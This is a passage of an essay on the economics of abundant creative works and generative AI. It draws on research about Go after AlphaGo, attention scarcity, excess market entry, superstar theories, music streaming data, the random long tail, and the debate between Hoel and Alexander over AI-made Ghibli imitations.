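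Tools such as the camera, the piano and the electric guitar each let people do something they couldn't do before, but the millionth song made with an existing tool may not.

Artbreeder, a website where people blend computer-generated pictures into new ones, records which picture came from which, so it shows more directly how works serve as ingredients for others. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on creativity, describes a study of 130,882 lineages of these remixes. The more novel pictures led to more popular remixes, but users preferred to build on simpler, less novel pictures, and the lineages drifted toward a few recurring themes. There was apparently room for new work that most users did not pursue.

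Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, predicts that this kind of narrowing can reverse. Standardized pieces are easier to combine, so a screenwriter could put characters from a science fiction epic into a standard Western plot and have AI blend the dialogue. Diversity would fall at first, then recover only if people chose and combined the machine's output instead of accepting it as is. Ghafouri offers this as a framework for future tests.

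### Go after AlphaGo

Archives of the board game Go avoid the problem of hindsight because they keep failed ideas along with successful ones. They can show whether a machine's ideas lead people to new ones of their own. But Go differs from art in that a strong move stays strong however often people copy it, so the game can't show whether audiences tire of near-copies.

In March 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, published on DeepMind's website a year later, Baker and Fan (2017) wrote that players of all levels were testing new moves and rethinking centuries of inherited knowledge. DeepMind stood to benefit from this claim, but independent evidence soon supported it.

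In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by how close its chance of winning came to that of the move a superhuman program would have chosen, using the program's estimates for both. Professionals played significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and such moves became associated with better decisions.

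The comparison is between years and includes no professionals who went without AI, so other changes could have contributed. A program also graded the play, so players who had learned to play like one would score well, though this is a modest concern when the program can beat every human player. Copying doesn't seem to explain the whole result, since Youngblood and colleagues conclude that novelty and quality rose without direct copying of AlphaGo's moves.

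The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but its pace of change returned to the earlier level within a few years, and no new family of openings appeared. By contrast, young Japanese professionals had transformed the opening in the early 1930s without machines, although most of their experiments later fell out of use.

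Beheim also found that players have recorded only 256 of the 16,902 possible two-move openings, and that eight of them account for 90% of games. Go players may be timid, or the other openings may be bad. Later programs that learned the game without studying human play ended up with much the same openings that people already preferred, so people seem to have found most of what was worth finding in this small part of Go. But two moves are a coarse measure. The first seven moves can be played in more than 94 quadrillion ways, and the novel moves that Shin and colleagues counted could come later in a familiar opening.

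*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) suggests that the change extended beyond the opening. It measures how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained more tightly linked positions than their predecessors did, close to those in games between programs. But a higher score on this measure is not by itself a sign of better play, since beginners' games score higher than experts' because beginners get into messy local fights.

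Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment that shows more clearly how people can adopt a machine's idea and pass it on. Only one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When the experimenters put three AI agents among the first generation of players, the strategy spread and survived through four more generations made up entirely of humans.

### More novelty, less variety

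Players who break with tradition may all do so in the same way. Diversity in Go openings peaked in the early 1980s, when the game had about half as many players as it does now, and was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. Beheim connects the decline with a change in who played whom, as many small groups merged into a few large ones. The decline began before AI, whose arrival brought a moderate recovery.

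Chess provides better evidence that AI itself reduces variety. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 players on Lichess, a website that lets people ask an AI to review their finished games. They used 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments and found that the reviews caused players to converge on common strategies. Players who used the reviews improved, but the average gain disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for how motivated the players were.

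Many experts see the same thing at higher levels. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened the differences in style between players. This is opinion, and it may partly reflect nostalgia for past masters. In the same survey, 70% agreed that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely.

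## The view that attention is scarce and new works add little

However many works a field has room for, people need time to hear, read or watch them. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, made this point in a 1971 essay on organizations, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He compared this to rabbits making lettuce scarce as they multiply.

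Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on its recipients. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, counting the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. A song that costs nothing to make still takes three minutes of each listener's time. Streaming services received an average of 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025, according to the *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from the entertainment data company Luminate. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take 221 days to play.

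### A case against new books

In *Culture Is Not About Esthetics*, the essayist Gwern Branwen draws an extreme conclusion from this shortage of attention, though he asks readers not to take it too seriously. He begins by arguing that if everyone received 100 free apples a week, a farmer who grew more would be wasting his time. He then applies the analogy to novels, counting those that won science fiction's two most prestigious awards over 50 years. There are about 100, which would take two years to read at one a week. Adding sequels, prequels and runners-up extends that to eight years.

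He says he wouldn't have noticed if the science fiction industry had collapsed on the day he started, and he might even have been better off. He spent time on Brandon Sanderson's *Mistborn* trilogy, which was good, and so put off Gene Wolfe's *The Book of the Long Sun*, which he enjoyed more.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Society should discourage economically inefficient activities, or at least not encourage them.
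2. Making a new good is inefficient if an existing one fills the same need equally well.
3. Existing art would satisfy audiences as well as new art does.
4. From 2 and 3, making new art is inefficient.
5. From 1 and 4, society should discourage new art.

Gwern wants to end subsidies for new fiction and suggests that society might even tax it. He exempts scientific research, since old results can't replace new ones.

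Most objections are to the third premise. One is that new works deal with new circumstances. *Response to Gwern* (2014), a blog post, points out that Shakespeare wrote nothing about the mistreatment of animals, and that gay audiences now have films and books that used to be unavailable. Gwern expects this objection and answers that fiction is a bad way to discuss important matters because it persuades people without evidence. In Gwern's view, fiction is dangerous if it influences society, and nobody would miss it if it doesn't. The blog post replies that persuasion can also save lives, as when Development Media International uses drama to change people's behavior in poor countries. The objection gives a good reason to make some new works, but it doesn't cover the many songs and novels about old subjects such as love and jealousy.

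Another objection is that tastes differ. Gwern imagines a reader named Bob who wants a novel about pirates fighting ninjas, and doubts that Bob is so picky that none of the 32 million books in the Library of Congress would please him as much. This is easier to believe about someone who reads English. As the blog post says, a person whose language is spoken in only one poor country may have very little to choose from. (A good translation might help that person as much as a new book.)

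Gwern accepts that young art forms are an exception. Even the best arcade games of the 1980s have trouble competing with mediocre recent ones, so players do need new games. But he thinks the exception is temporary, because any form that lasts a century builds up enough masterpieces to fill a lifetime, which he puts at about 500,000 hours.

Gwern argues that old works are just as satisfying as new ones, and that people keep choosing new ones because of marketing, habit and impatience. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who considered what would happen if a law banned new art and publishers reissued works from 30 or 50 years ago. Cowen thought that audiences would adjust and that some of the more obscure books from that period would become bestsellers. This is only a guess, but it is not obvious that audiences would suffer much.

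The second premise leaves out the people who make art. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), the economist Moshe Adler uses the term "psychic income" for the satisfaction that artists get from their work. When an artist gives up, nobody else gains that satisfaction, whereas a shop that closes loses its sales to rivals. A novel can therefore be worth writing even if it adds nothing for readers. This defense applies much less to songs that a company generates by the thousand.

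Cheap production also changes the argument, which Gwern sums up by saying that old works are as good as new ones and cheaper. If a new work costs almost nothing to make, it wastes almost no labor even when it is superfluous, but it can still waste the audience's time.

### Most of the audience comes from somewhere else

Suppose that a new television series draws 1,000 hours of viewing, and that its viewers would have spent 950 of those hours on other series. The other 50 are extra viewing, worth 1 euro an hour to the viewers after allowing for whatever they would have done instead. In the 950 diverted hours, people enjoy the new series only slightly more than what they would have watched, by 2 cents an hour. The total gain is:

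50 × €1 + 950 × €0.02 = €50 + €19 = €69

Anyone who looked at the audience figure and valued every hour at a euro would have guessed 1,000 euros.

The answer depends heavily on how much better the new series is. If viewers valued it at 20 cents more an hour instead of 2, the gain would be 240 euros.

As with the second album in the imaginary town, the maker could profit from a series that cost more to make than the 69 euros of value it added. If a machine made it for nothing, society would gain the full 69 euros, but Simon's point about attention would still apply. If 10,000 people each took 30 seconds to decide whether to watch, they would spend 83 hours. At a euro an hour, that time is worth 83 euros, more than the series added.

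Economists call it business stealing when a new firm takes sales from existing ones. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed how this can lead too many firms to enter a market, because a newcomer counts all of its sales as a gain, including those it takes from rivals.

In their simplest example, the firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. Let S be the size of the market relative to the cost of setting up a firm. Firms stop entering when the next one would lose money, which happens at about

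(N + 1)² = S

where N is the number of firms. Total welfare is highest when

(N + 1)³ = S

If S is 64, seven firms enter, although three would be best. If S is 729, 26 enter and eight would be best. Despite the many extra firms, the waste is only 7.8% of the market's potential value in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

Songs differ from one another, however, as do novels, and this variety has the opposite effect. A newcomer that offers something different gives buyers a benefit it can't fully collect in its price, so too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that either effect can be larger. Some new works also lead people to older ones. When Netflix released a documentary about the Red Hot Chili Peppers in March 2026, the band's US streams rose 11% that week, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras,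 2014) found that if newcomers increase their rivals' business, free entry always produces too few firms.

Mankiw and Whinston found that as the cost of setting up a firm approaches zero, the number of surplus firms can grow without limit while the loss to society shrinks to zero. Machine-made songs now cost almost nothing to produce, and by this reasoning a million unnecessary ones do no harm if nobody spent anything on them. But the result leaves out the time audiences spend sorting through the songs, and it requires that firms have almost no power over prices when there are many of them.

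Mankiw and Whinston's example of a cartel shows why the second condition matters. If firms keep prices at the monopoly level, new firms keep entering until set-up costs use up all the profit. As set-up costs fall, more firms enter, and the loss approaches half of the market's potential value.

Music streaming resembles the cartel in that a new song's income comes largely out of other artists' shares. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). If all songs shared a fixed pool of $1 million equally and each cost $1,000 to make, people would keep adding songs until there were 1,000. If the cost fell to $1, they would keep going until there were a million, and total spending would still be $1 million. Real shares are very unequal, but anyone who can make songs for less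 than the average payout has the same reason to add more.

### Too many radio stations

Radio is a good place to measure excess entry, because a station's costs don't depend on how many people listen and advertisers put a price on each listener. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations in a city. They concluded that free entry, compared with the best number of stations, cost stations and advertisers the equivalent of 45% of the industry's revenue.

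This figure leaves out the value to listeners, who pay nothing, so there is no record of what a wider choice is worth to them. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the actual number of stations would be ideal if additional programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as additional listeners were to advertisers. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 135 US metropolitan areas, advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening, which puts the threshold at around 14 cents an hour. Many people would pay that to keep the only station in town but might not pay it for a twentieth station.

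The first study treated all stations as equally different from one another, which can exaggerate business stealing, because a new jazz station takes few listeners from a country station. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, used data from 2001 and allowed for differences in format and quality. They found about twice the ideal number of stations, compared with four times in the first study. They also tried several ways of putting a money value on listeners' enjoyment, and concluded that there were probably still too many stations.

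They also found too much quality. In at least 80% of the markets with high-quality stations, turning one of them into a low-quality station would have left stations and advertisers better off overall. A better station costs more to run, and presumably wins many of its listeners from other stations.

### Why a few works get most of the attention

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen attributed superstar markets, in which a few sellers take most of the income, to differences in talent combined with cheap copying. A singer in a theater can perform for only so many people, which leaves an audience for lesser singers in other theaters. With recordings, everyone can listen to the best singer, so someone who is only slightly better than the others can earn far more.

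Adler published a rival theory in 1985, in which stars need not be more talented than many artists who fail. People enjoy music more when they know more about it. They learn by listening, reading about the artist and talking to friends, and the last two are easier if the artist is already popular. Listeners therefore gain from choosing what other people choose, and an early lead that came from pure luck can keep growing. The less famous artists then seem worse, partly because listeners have had less practice at enjoying them.

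Adler mentions a historical account of how Albert Einstein became famous. In 1921 thousands of Jewish New Yorkers went to the port to greet a Zionist delegation led by Chaim Weizmann. Newspapers reported that the crowd was excited about Einstein, who was traveling with the delegation, and his theory of relativity. Interviews followed, and Einstein became the symbol of genius, although by this account Niels Bohr had contributed just as much to science.

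An example adapted from one that Adler discusses shows how much the two theories disagree about a flood of new works. Each listener would pay $2 for the star's album and $1 for a lesser artist's, and copies cost nothing. The star can't charge more than $1, because the lesser artist could then win her customers by cutting his price to nearly zero. Now a machine produces a free album worth $1.90 to each listener. In Rosen's theory, the star has to drop her price to 10 cents, and each listener is 90 cents better off. But society gains nothing, since the star loses exactly what the listeners gain.

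In Adler's theory, listeners also value having a favorite in common. If that is worth an extra $3 to each of them, the star's album is worth $5, and she can charge up to $3.10 even though the machine's album is free. She could still charge $3 if the machine's album were just as good as hers. Rosen's theory therefore implies that stars would lose most of their income once machines could nearly match them, while Adler's implies that they could keep it and that excellent new works might find no audience.

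The chance of stardom may also attract too many people. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook have argued that it tempts artists to give up better prospects elsewhere. Rosen doubted that this was a large problem, because most hopefuls quickly discover their odds and quit. They are less likely to quit when releasing more albums costs almost nothing.

### Running the same market eight times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how far success depends on luck. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started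 at zero, so each world repeated the same market from the beginning.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose on their own, and different songs won in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown," by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent listeners' top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

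In the first half of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second half, participants in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top. The ranked list made success more unequal and harder to predict.

The results are hard to explain by talent alone, but they don't quite confirm Adler's theory either. The participants were strangers who had no chance to discuss the songs, so they can't have gained much from listening to the same ones. They probably used the download counts as a hint about what was worth trying. They could have played all 48 songs in about three hours. Someone who faces millions of songs needs such hints far more, so a large increase in new works could make success depend more on luck.

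In a follow-up with about 12,000 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of them false counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best ones eventually recovered. These participants also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that the false counts led them to music they liked less.

Gwern cites both experiments to support his case. He argues that if rankings have little to do with quality, people should care less about the production of new works. But this complicates his own advice to read the best old books. If fame is partly luck, the famous old books may be no better than many forgotten ones, and old books need as much sorting as new ones.

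### Shorter turns at the top

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, measured how long the public stays interested in a topic. Hashtags that reached Twitter's 50 most used stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Interest peaked about as high as before but rose and fell more steeply. They found similar acceleration in film ticket sales over 40 years, phrases from a century of books, Google searches and Reddit comments, but not in Wikipedia or scientific papers.

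The researchers reproduced the pattern with a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention and people get bored with each one. When they sped up the production and consumption of content, each topic held attention for less time. The model shows that abundance could cause the acceleration, but other explanations might fit too, such as changes in how Twitter chose what to show people. The study also concerns what crowds talk about, so it doesn't show that individuals have shorter attention spans or that they enjoy a film less because the conversation moves on sooner.

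### Who gets the streams

Luminate counted 253 million audio tracks on streaming services worldwide in 2025. The table combines some of its categories.

| Streams in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 million | 22% |
| 1 to 10 | 65 million | 26% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 103 million | 41% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 29 million | 11% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 0.2% |
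| More than 50 million | 12,000 | 0.005% |

Tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams, about one in every 470, accounted for 49.4% of all listening. The 88% of tracks with 1,000 streams or fewer accounted for less than 1%, even if each is counted at the top of its stream range. Almost nobody plays a typical track, so it takes almost no listening away from other tracks.

The number of tracks rose by 37.9 million in 2025, and 86% of that increase was in tracks with 100 streams or fewer. Much of the machine-made music also seems to attract few listeners. Michigan Public reports that AI-generated tracks make up about 44% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer but less than 3% of its streams. Both theories of stardom could explain this. Listeners may have no reason to try unknown artists, as Adler would argue, or most of the new tracks may be worse, as Rosen could argue.

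Most music listening is to older tracks. In the United States, tracks up to 18 months old received 334 billion streams in 2025, about 24% of the total. In Québec the share is 28%, according to Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Growth of music streaming slows*. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams," from 1977, was the 28th most streamed song in the United States. According to Luminate, tracks more than five years old made up 75% of US rock streams in the first half of 2026, up five percentage points in a year.

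These figures make new music look more neglected than it is. Judging by the rate of new releases, tracks from the past 18 months make up roughly 22% of all tracks, so their share of listening is about proportional to their number. Television and film are similar. Older and licensed titles on the main US streaming services draw nearly four times as many viewing hours as the services' own original productions, but there are about 19,000 of them, compared with about 7,000 originals. The average older or licensed title therefore gets only about one and a half times as many hours as the average original.

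Luminate also reports that 60% of Generation Z listeners say they mostly listen to music from the 1990s or earlier, up from 18% in 2021. This might support Gwern's view, but it is hard to reconcile with what people play. In 2025, songs from the 1990s and earlier made up only about 12% of US streams among the 500,000 most popular tracks.

Year-to-year changes are better evidence that new works compete for a limited audience. In 2025 the number of new tracks arriving each day rose 7% and total US streaming grew, yet streams of tracks up to 18 months old fell 1.6%. But this is only one year's change, and the year before had an unusual number of hit pop albums. Total listening can also grow. Worldwide streams rose 9.8% in the first half of 2026, with faster growth outside the United States, though probably more because of new subscribers than new songs.

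## The view that more attempts yield better works

In the Music Lab experiments, luck strongly affected which songs became hits. Gwern took this as a reason to care less about new works, but some economists draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can predict what people will love, the companies that choose what to release must be rejecting some of the best works, and cheaper release would let those works reach the public.

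Joel Waldfogel, one of the economists who concluded that there were too many radio stations, has argued for this view in several studies. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) use the term "random long tail" for the gain from releasing more works when nobody knows which will be good. The ordinary long tail is the gain from being able to buy obscure existing works that a local shop has no room for. The random long tail comes instead from works that nobody would have released when releasing a work cost more.

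### Ten songs and two thresholds

Suppose a record label has demos of ten songs. It forecasts what each would earn and releases the ones it expects to earn more than they cost.

| Song | Forecast sales | Actual sales if released |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| C | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| D | $45,000 | $3,000 |
| E | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| F | $30,000 | $10,000 |
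| G | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| H | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| I | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| J | $2,000 | $2,000 |

When a release costs $50,000, the label puts out A, B and C, which earn $158,000 in sales. If the cost falls to $5,000, it also puts out D, E, F and G, which earn another $137,000. Nearly all of that comes from E, which the label had ranked fifth but which sells the most of the ten.

With perfect forecasts, the label would have released E from the start, along with A and C, for total sales of $270,000. The lower cost would then add only the ordinary long tail of B, F, H and I, which together sell $36,000. The rest of the gain would disappear because there would be no surprise hits left to release.

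Three perfectly chosen songs have sales of $270,000, almost as much as the $295,000 from seven badly chosen ones. Releasing songs cheaply therefore helps largely because labels are poor at predicting which will sell, and a label that predicted better would gain less from it.

The example also leaves out business stealing, which would make the gain to listeners smaller than E's sales suggest.

### Recorded music after 2000

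The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though revenue had been collapsing since the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999. Aguiar and Waldfogel used sales of digital tracks in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries to find out what the extra releases were worth to listeners.

They modeled each person as choosing every month between the available songs and buying nothing, and worked out each song's appeal from its share of sales. In this model, consumer surplus is proportional to

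ln(1 + D^(1 − σ))

where D grows with the number of songs and their appeal, and σ (sigma) measures how much songs compete with one another. If σ were 1, new songs would only take buyers from old ones. Their estimate was about 0.75, which implies a lot of business stealing. Doubling the number of songs at every level of appeal would double D but raise consumer surplus by less than 20%.

They forecast the appeal of each song released in the United States in 2011, using facts such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label. The forecast explained 32% of the variation in the songs' actual appeal. They then removed the two-thirds of songs with the lowest forecasts, as if release had stayed expensive, and calculated that listeners would have lost $10.09 million that year. Removing the two-thirds that actually sold worst would have cost listeners only $0.51 million. The benefit from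 the random long tail was therefore about 20 times as large as the benefit from the ordinary one.

That ratio depends heavily on how accurate the forecast is. Aguiar and Waldfogel based theirs on who made a song and what kind of song it was, but a label's staff can also listen to it. When Aguiar and Waldfogel artificially improved the forecast so that it explained 43% of the variation, the ratio fell to 7.6. Nobody knows how well labels predict, so the ratio of 20 may be too high.

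The sums are also small. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra music released since 2000 was worth about $43 million to Americans in 2011, or 14 cents each, when recorded music sales were $7 billion. By the same model, being able to buy all 2.2 million available tracks instead of the 100,000 most popular was worth $86 million. For an equal increase in the number of songs, the random long tail brings a much larger benefit than wider choice among existing tracks, but online stores increased that choice by far more than threefold.

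### Books, films and television

Waldfogel (2022) repeated the comparison for other media in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*. The table also includes the figures for music.

| Medium | Variation in success that the forecast explained | Random long tail as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 20 |
| Television | 11% | 13 |
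| Books | 22% | 9 |
| Films | 57% | 4 |

Films turned out to be the easiest to predict, although the screenwriter William Goldman wrote that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. One reason may be that the forecast included each film's budget, which partly reflects what the studio expected.

These estimates are rougher than the one for music. Waldfogel had to measure the success of films and television series by how many people rated them on IMDb, and his book data covered only bestsellers. He also estimated that films that exist only because of digitization bring in about 10% of film revenue, or $6.3 billion a year, but he didn't subtract what people would have spent on other films. The music estimate does allow for this, and the gain there was only 0.6% of sales.

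### Were the newer works better?

If the theory is right, the best new works should have improved as releases multiplied. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017) collects several tests of this.

For music, he combined a few dozen critics' lists of the best albums into an index of how many acclaimed works came out each year. The index peaked around 1970, fell, and was flat after 1999. He also measured how much people used music from each year, adjusting for the decline in use as songs get older. For example, one can compare the airplay of 2005 songs in 2008 with that of 2002 songs in 2005, when both were three years old. By this measure, music released after 1999 was better than music from the 1990s. An index based on sales awards, such as gold records, also rose.

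The airplay data cover only 2004 to 2008, so songs released more than four years apart can't be compared at the same age. The awards data go back to 1970, which makes them less dependent on the taste of one decade, but they end in the early 2000s and can show only the start of any improvement.

Waldfogel counted the films that scored at least 87 out of 100 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. There were fewer than 40 in 1993, an average of about 80 a year after 2000, and 100 in 2012. The ratings of each year's top 25 new television series also rose.

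Audiences therefore seem to have gained more good films to choose from. However, the number of feature films made in the United States rose about sixfold between 1990 and 2010, much faster than the number of acclaimed ones. Karnofsky would expect this if good ideas were getting harder to find, but it would also happen if film-makers were going ahead with less promising projects.

Better works might have appeared without digitization, so Waldfogel also checked whether the successes included works that traditional companies would probably have rejected. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010. Self-published books made up none of the bestsellers in 2007 but more than 10% in 2014, including over 40% of romance bestsellers. *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, in strategy+business, reports that his book *Digital Renaissance*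 gives the novels *The Martian* and *Still Alice* as examples of self-published successes.

This is good evidence that publishers miss hits, though the shares probably overstate how often, because some writers who could have found a publisher may have chosen to self-publish as it became more profitable.

Some of the improvement may also have been temporary. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel suggested that writers may have been releasing a backlog of books they hadn't been able to publish. He also pointed out that Netflix and Amazon were spending enormous sums to outdo each other, which might not last.

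### From cheap release to cheap production

Digitization made it much cheaper to record and release a song, but somebody still had to write it. With generative AI, the writing takes little time or effort. For generative AI to bring the same kind of gain as digitization, the extra works must come from the same range of quality as before, audiences must be able to find the good ones, and the effort of sorting must not rise with the number of works.

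Audiences evidently found good works after digitization, since independent labels and self-published authors did so well. Waldfogel thinks sorting good works from bad may even have become more efficient. A radio station with 100,000 listeners that tests a song by playing it ten times uses a million listens, while a streaming service can try the song on a few people at a time.

If a streaming service needed 1,000 listens to judge a song, testing all of the 106,000 tracks that arrived each day in 2025 would take 106 million listens a day, or about 3% of US streaming by Luminate's figures. Ten times as many tracks would take 28%. Long before that, the service would have to start guessing which tracks were worth testing. Like the record label, it would then rely on forecasts that miss some of the hits.

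More works could leave audiences worse off, though better automatic sorting could prevent this. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which AI content harms a market through "pollution". When this harm is small, more AI content always raises total welfare, but when it is large enough, more AI content lowers total welfare. We can't determine from the model which case applies to a real market.

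The most doubtful condition is that the extra works come from the same range of quality. Self-publishing let readers buy *The Martian* without changing how well it was written, but AI changes how people write. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI help sped up their early progress but made further effort much less rewarding, and many accepted a worse final picture to save time. If other artists respond the same way, AI will produce many more decent works but few excellent ones.

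Making more songs can make up for a lower average quality. Suppose the quality of human songs follows a bell curve and one in 1,000 is good enough to be a hit. If a machine's songs vary as much as people's but are worse on average by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), about one in 6,000 will be good enough. The machine would then need to make about six times as many songs to produce as many hits, which is easy when production is cheap.

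A narrower spread is far more damaging. If the machine's songs are as good as people's on average but vary only half as much, only about one in 3 billion will be good enough. At 106,000 songs a day, the first would take around 80 years. The effect would be much smaller if very good songs were more common than a bell curve implies, as they are with the Pareto tail discussed earlier. Still, a machine that reliably makes pleasant songs could be very useful but almost never produce a hit.

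The early evidence differs between media. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that books containing AI text attracted fewer readers and raised consumer surplus only modestly, though most of the gap in readership came from which authors chose to use AI. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the arrival of AI sellers in an image marketplace improved the quality and variety of what people bought but crowded out images made without AI.

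## The view that cheap imitations spoil the originals

A picture that nobody would pay for can still do harm if seeing it makes people enjoy an older picture less. In *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, a March 2025 essay on his website The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that AI was starting to have this effect on art in general.

His example was a days-old craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. OpenAI had released an image generator that could redraw photographs in that style, and the same day Grant Slatton, a software engineer in Seattle, posted a Ghibli-style picture of himself with his wife and dog. *Ghiblified by AI* (Rutecka and Cicha, 2026) reports that the post drew about 49.2 million views in a week. Brands and public figures joined in. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had set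 the software to refuse requests for the style of a living artist but to allow "broader studio styles."

Hoel converted a photo of his children reading into the Ghibli style and was delighted. By the third picture he was enjoying it less, and "a creeping sadness set in." He compared this to semantic satiation, in which a repeated word seems to lose its meaning, and he wrote out "Ghibli" over and over so readers could feel the effect.

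He argued that imitation is a form of repetition, so many imitations can make a style lose meaning, as a repeated word does, even if the copies are only close. He compared a scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months with a version he had prompted an AI to make in 30 seconds. The AI's version lacked the original's complexity and chaos, but he thought that enough pictures of this quality would make the originals feel less meaningful. He expected the damage to spread from Ghibli to all of art.

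Hoel's son picks a film every weekend, and it is always *Totoro*, which Hoel loves too. Hoel ends the essay by predicting that he will feel more distant from the film that weekend, because it will "just be more Ghibli."

He hadn't yet watched the film again when he wrote this. The example also raises a problem for his theory, since his children had seen the film often enough to know its scenes by heart, and he apparently still loved it. If repeated viewings had not spoiled the film, repetition alone can't easily explain why weaker imitations would. Perhaps it bothered him to know that anyone could now make one in seconds.

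A reader commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective objected that great works have always survived their imitators. Detective novelists have copied Sherlock Holmes for generations, and he is still brilliant. A reply, apparently from Hoel, conceded that culture could probably survive if AI models remained tools, but described as a nightmare a future in which anyone could generate a whole Ghibli production at the click of a button. This is weaker than the essay's claim that the damage had already begun.

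### Ultramarine, Caruso and Jerusalem

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in "The Colors of Her Coat" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Medieval painters made their best blue, ultramarine, from a stone mined in the mountains of Afghanistan. Alexander cites a rough estimate from the AI model Claude that medieval Europe produced about 30 kilograms a year, too little to paint a medium-sized wall. Painters saved it for the Virgin Mary's coat, so a peasant might see perfect blue only in church. Chemists learned to make ultramarine in the 19th century, and in the 20th the artist Yves Klein covered whole canvases with a synthetic version. Alexander admits that he would probably frown at one of these canvases and walk on.

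Alexander finds the same pattern elsewhere. By 1910 people with a phonograph could hear the tenor Enrico Caruso twenty times a day, so a performance in Naples would be "just more Caruso." A photographer could take a hundred pictures of Paris in a day, which ruined the trade in painted ones. Medieval pilgrims risked their lives to reach Jerusalem, and some had seizures from rapture when they arrived, whereas Alexander left after three days to look at the architecture in Tel Aviv.

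He grants that Hoel has some reason to worry. He writes that some of the earlier losses were bad, and that he has lost "something deep and beautiful" by being unable to marvel at a live Caruso opera. Yet he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph, and he has trouble explaining why. Having more music doesn't seem enough to make up for caring less about each piece, just as a thousand pleasant one-night stands don't add up to one great love affair. Cheap old art can make new art possible, and Ghibli itself depended on mass-produced images and bright colors. But he asks why anything would be scarce again if a data center could run 100,000 copies of an AI that was better than every human artist. The best he can offer is that each generation gets its own wonders, and people alive now can talk to an AI for the first time.

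Alexander's answer for individuals is to pay attention. The writer G. K. Chesterton held that the thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first, and Alexander suspects that Chesterton really experienced sunsets this way. Small children do something similar when they demand the same book every night. Alexander says that someone who can't enjoy *Totoro* after too many imitations has a "skill issue." He adds that this doesn't solve the problem for a whole society, because some people won't have the skill, and he supports Hoel's search for a broader solution.

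In Alexander's historical examples, wider access to the art made up for the loss. The phonograph brought people Caruso's own voice, and a photograph of a Lippi painting shows the painting. That benefit is mostly missing from the Ghibli craze, because a Ghibli-style family portrait doesn't bring anyone a Ghibli film. People in 2025 gained the fun of making the pictures instead.

### How long the loss lasts

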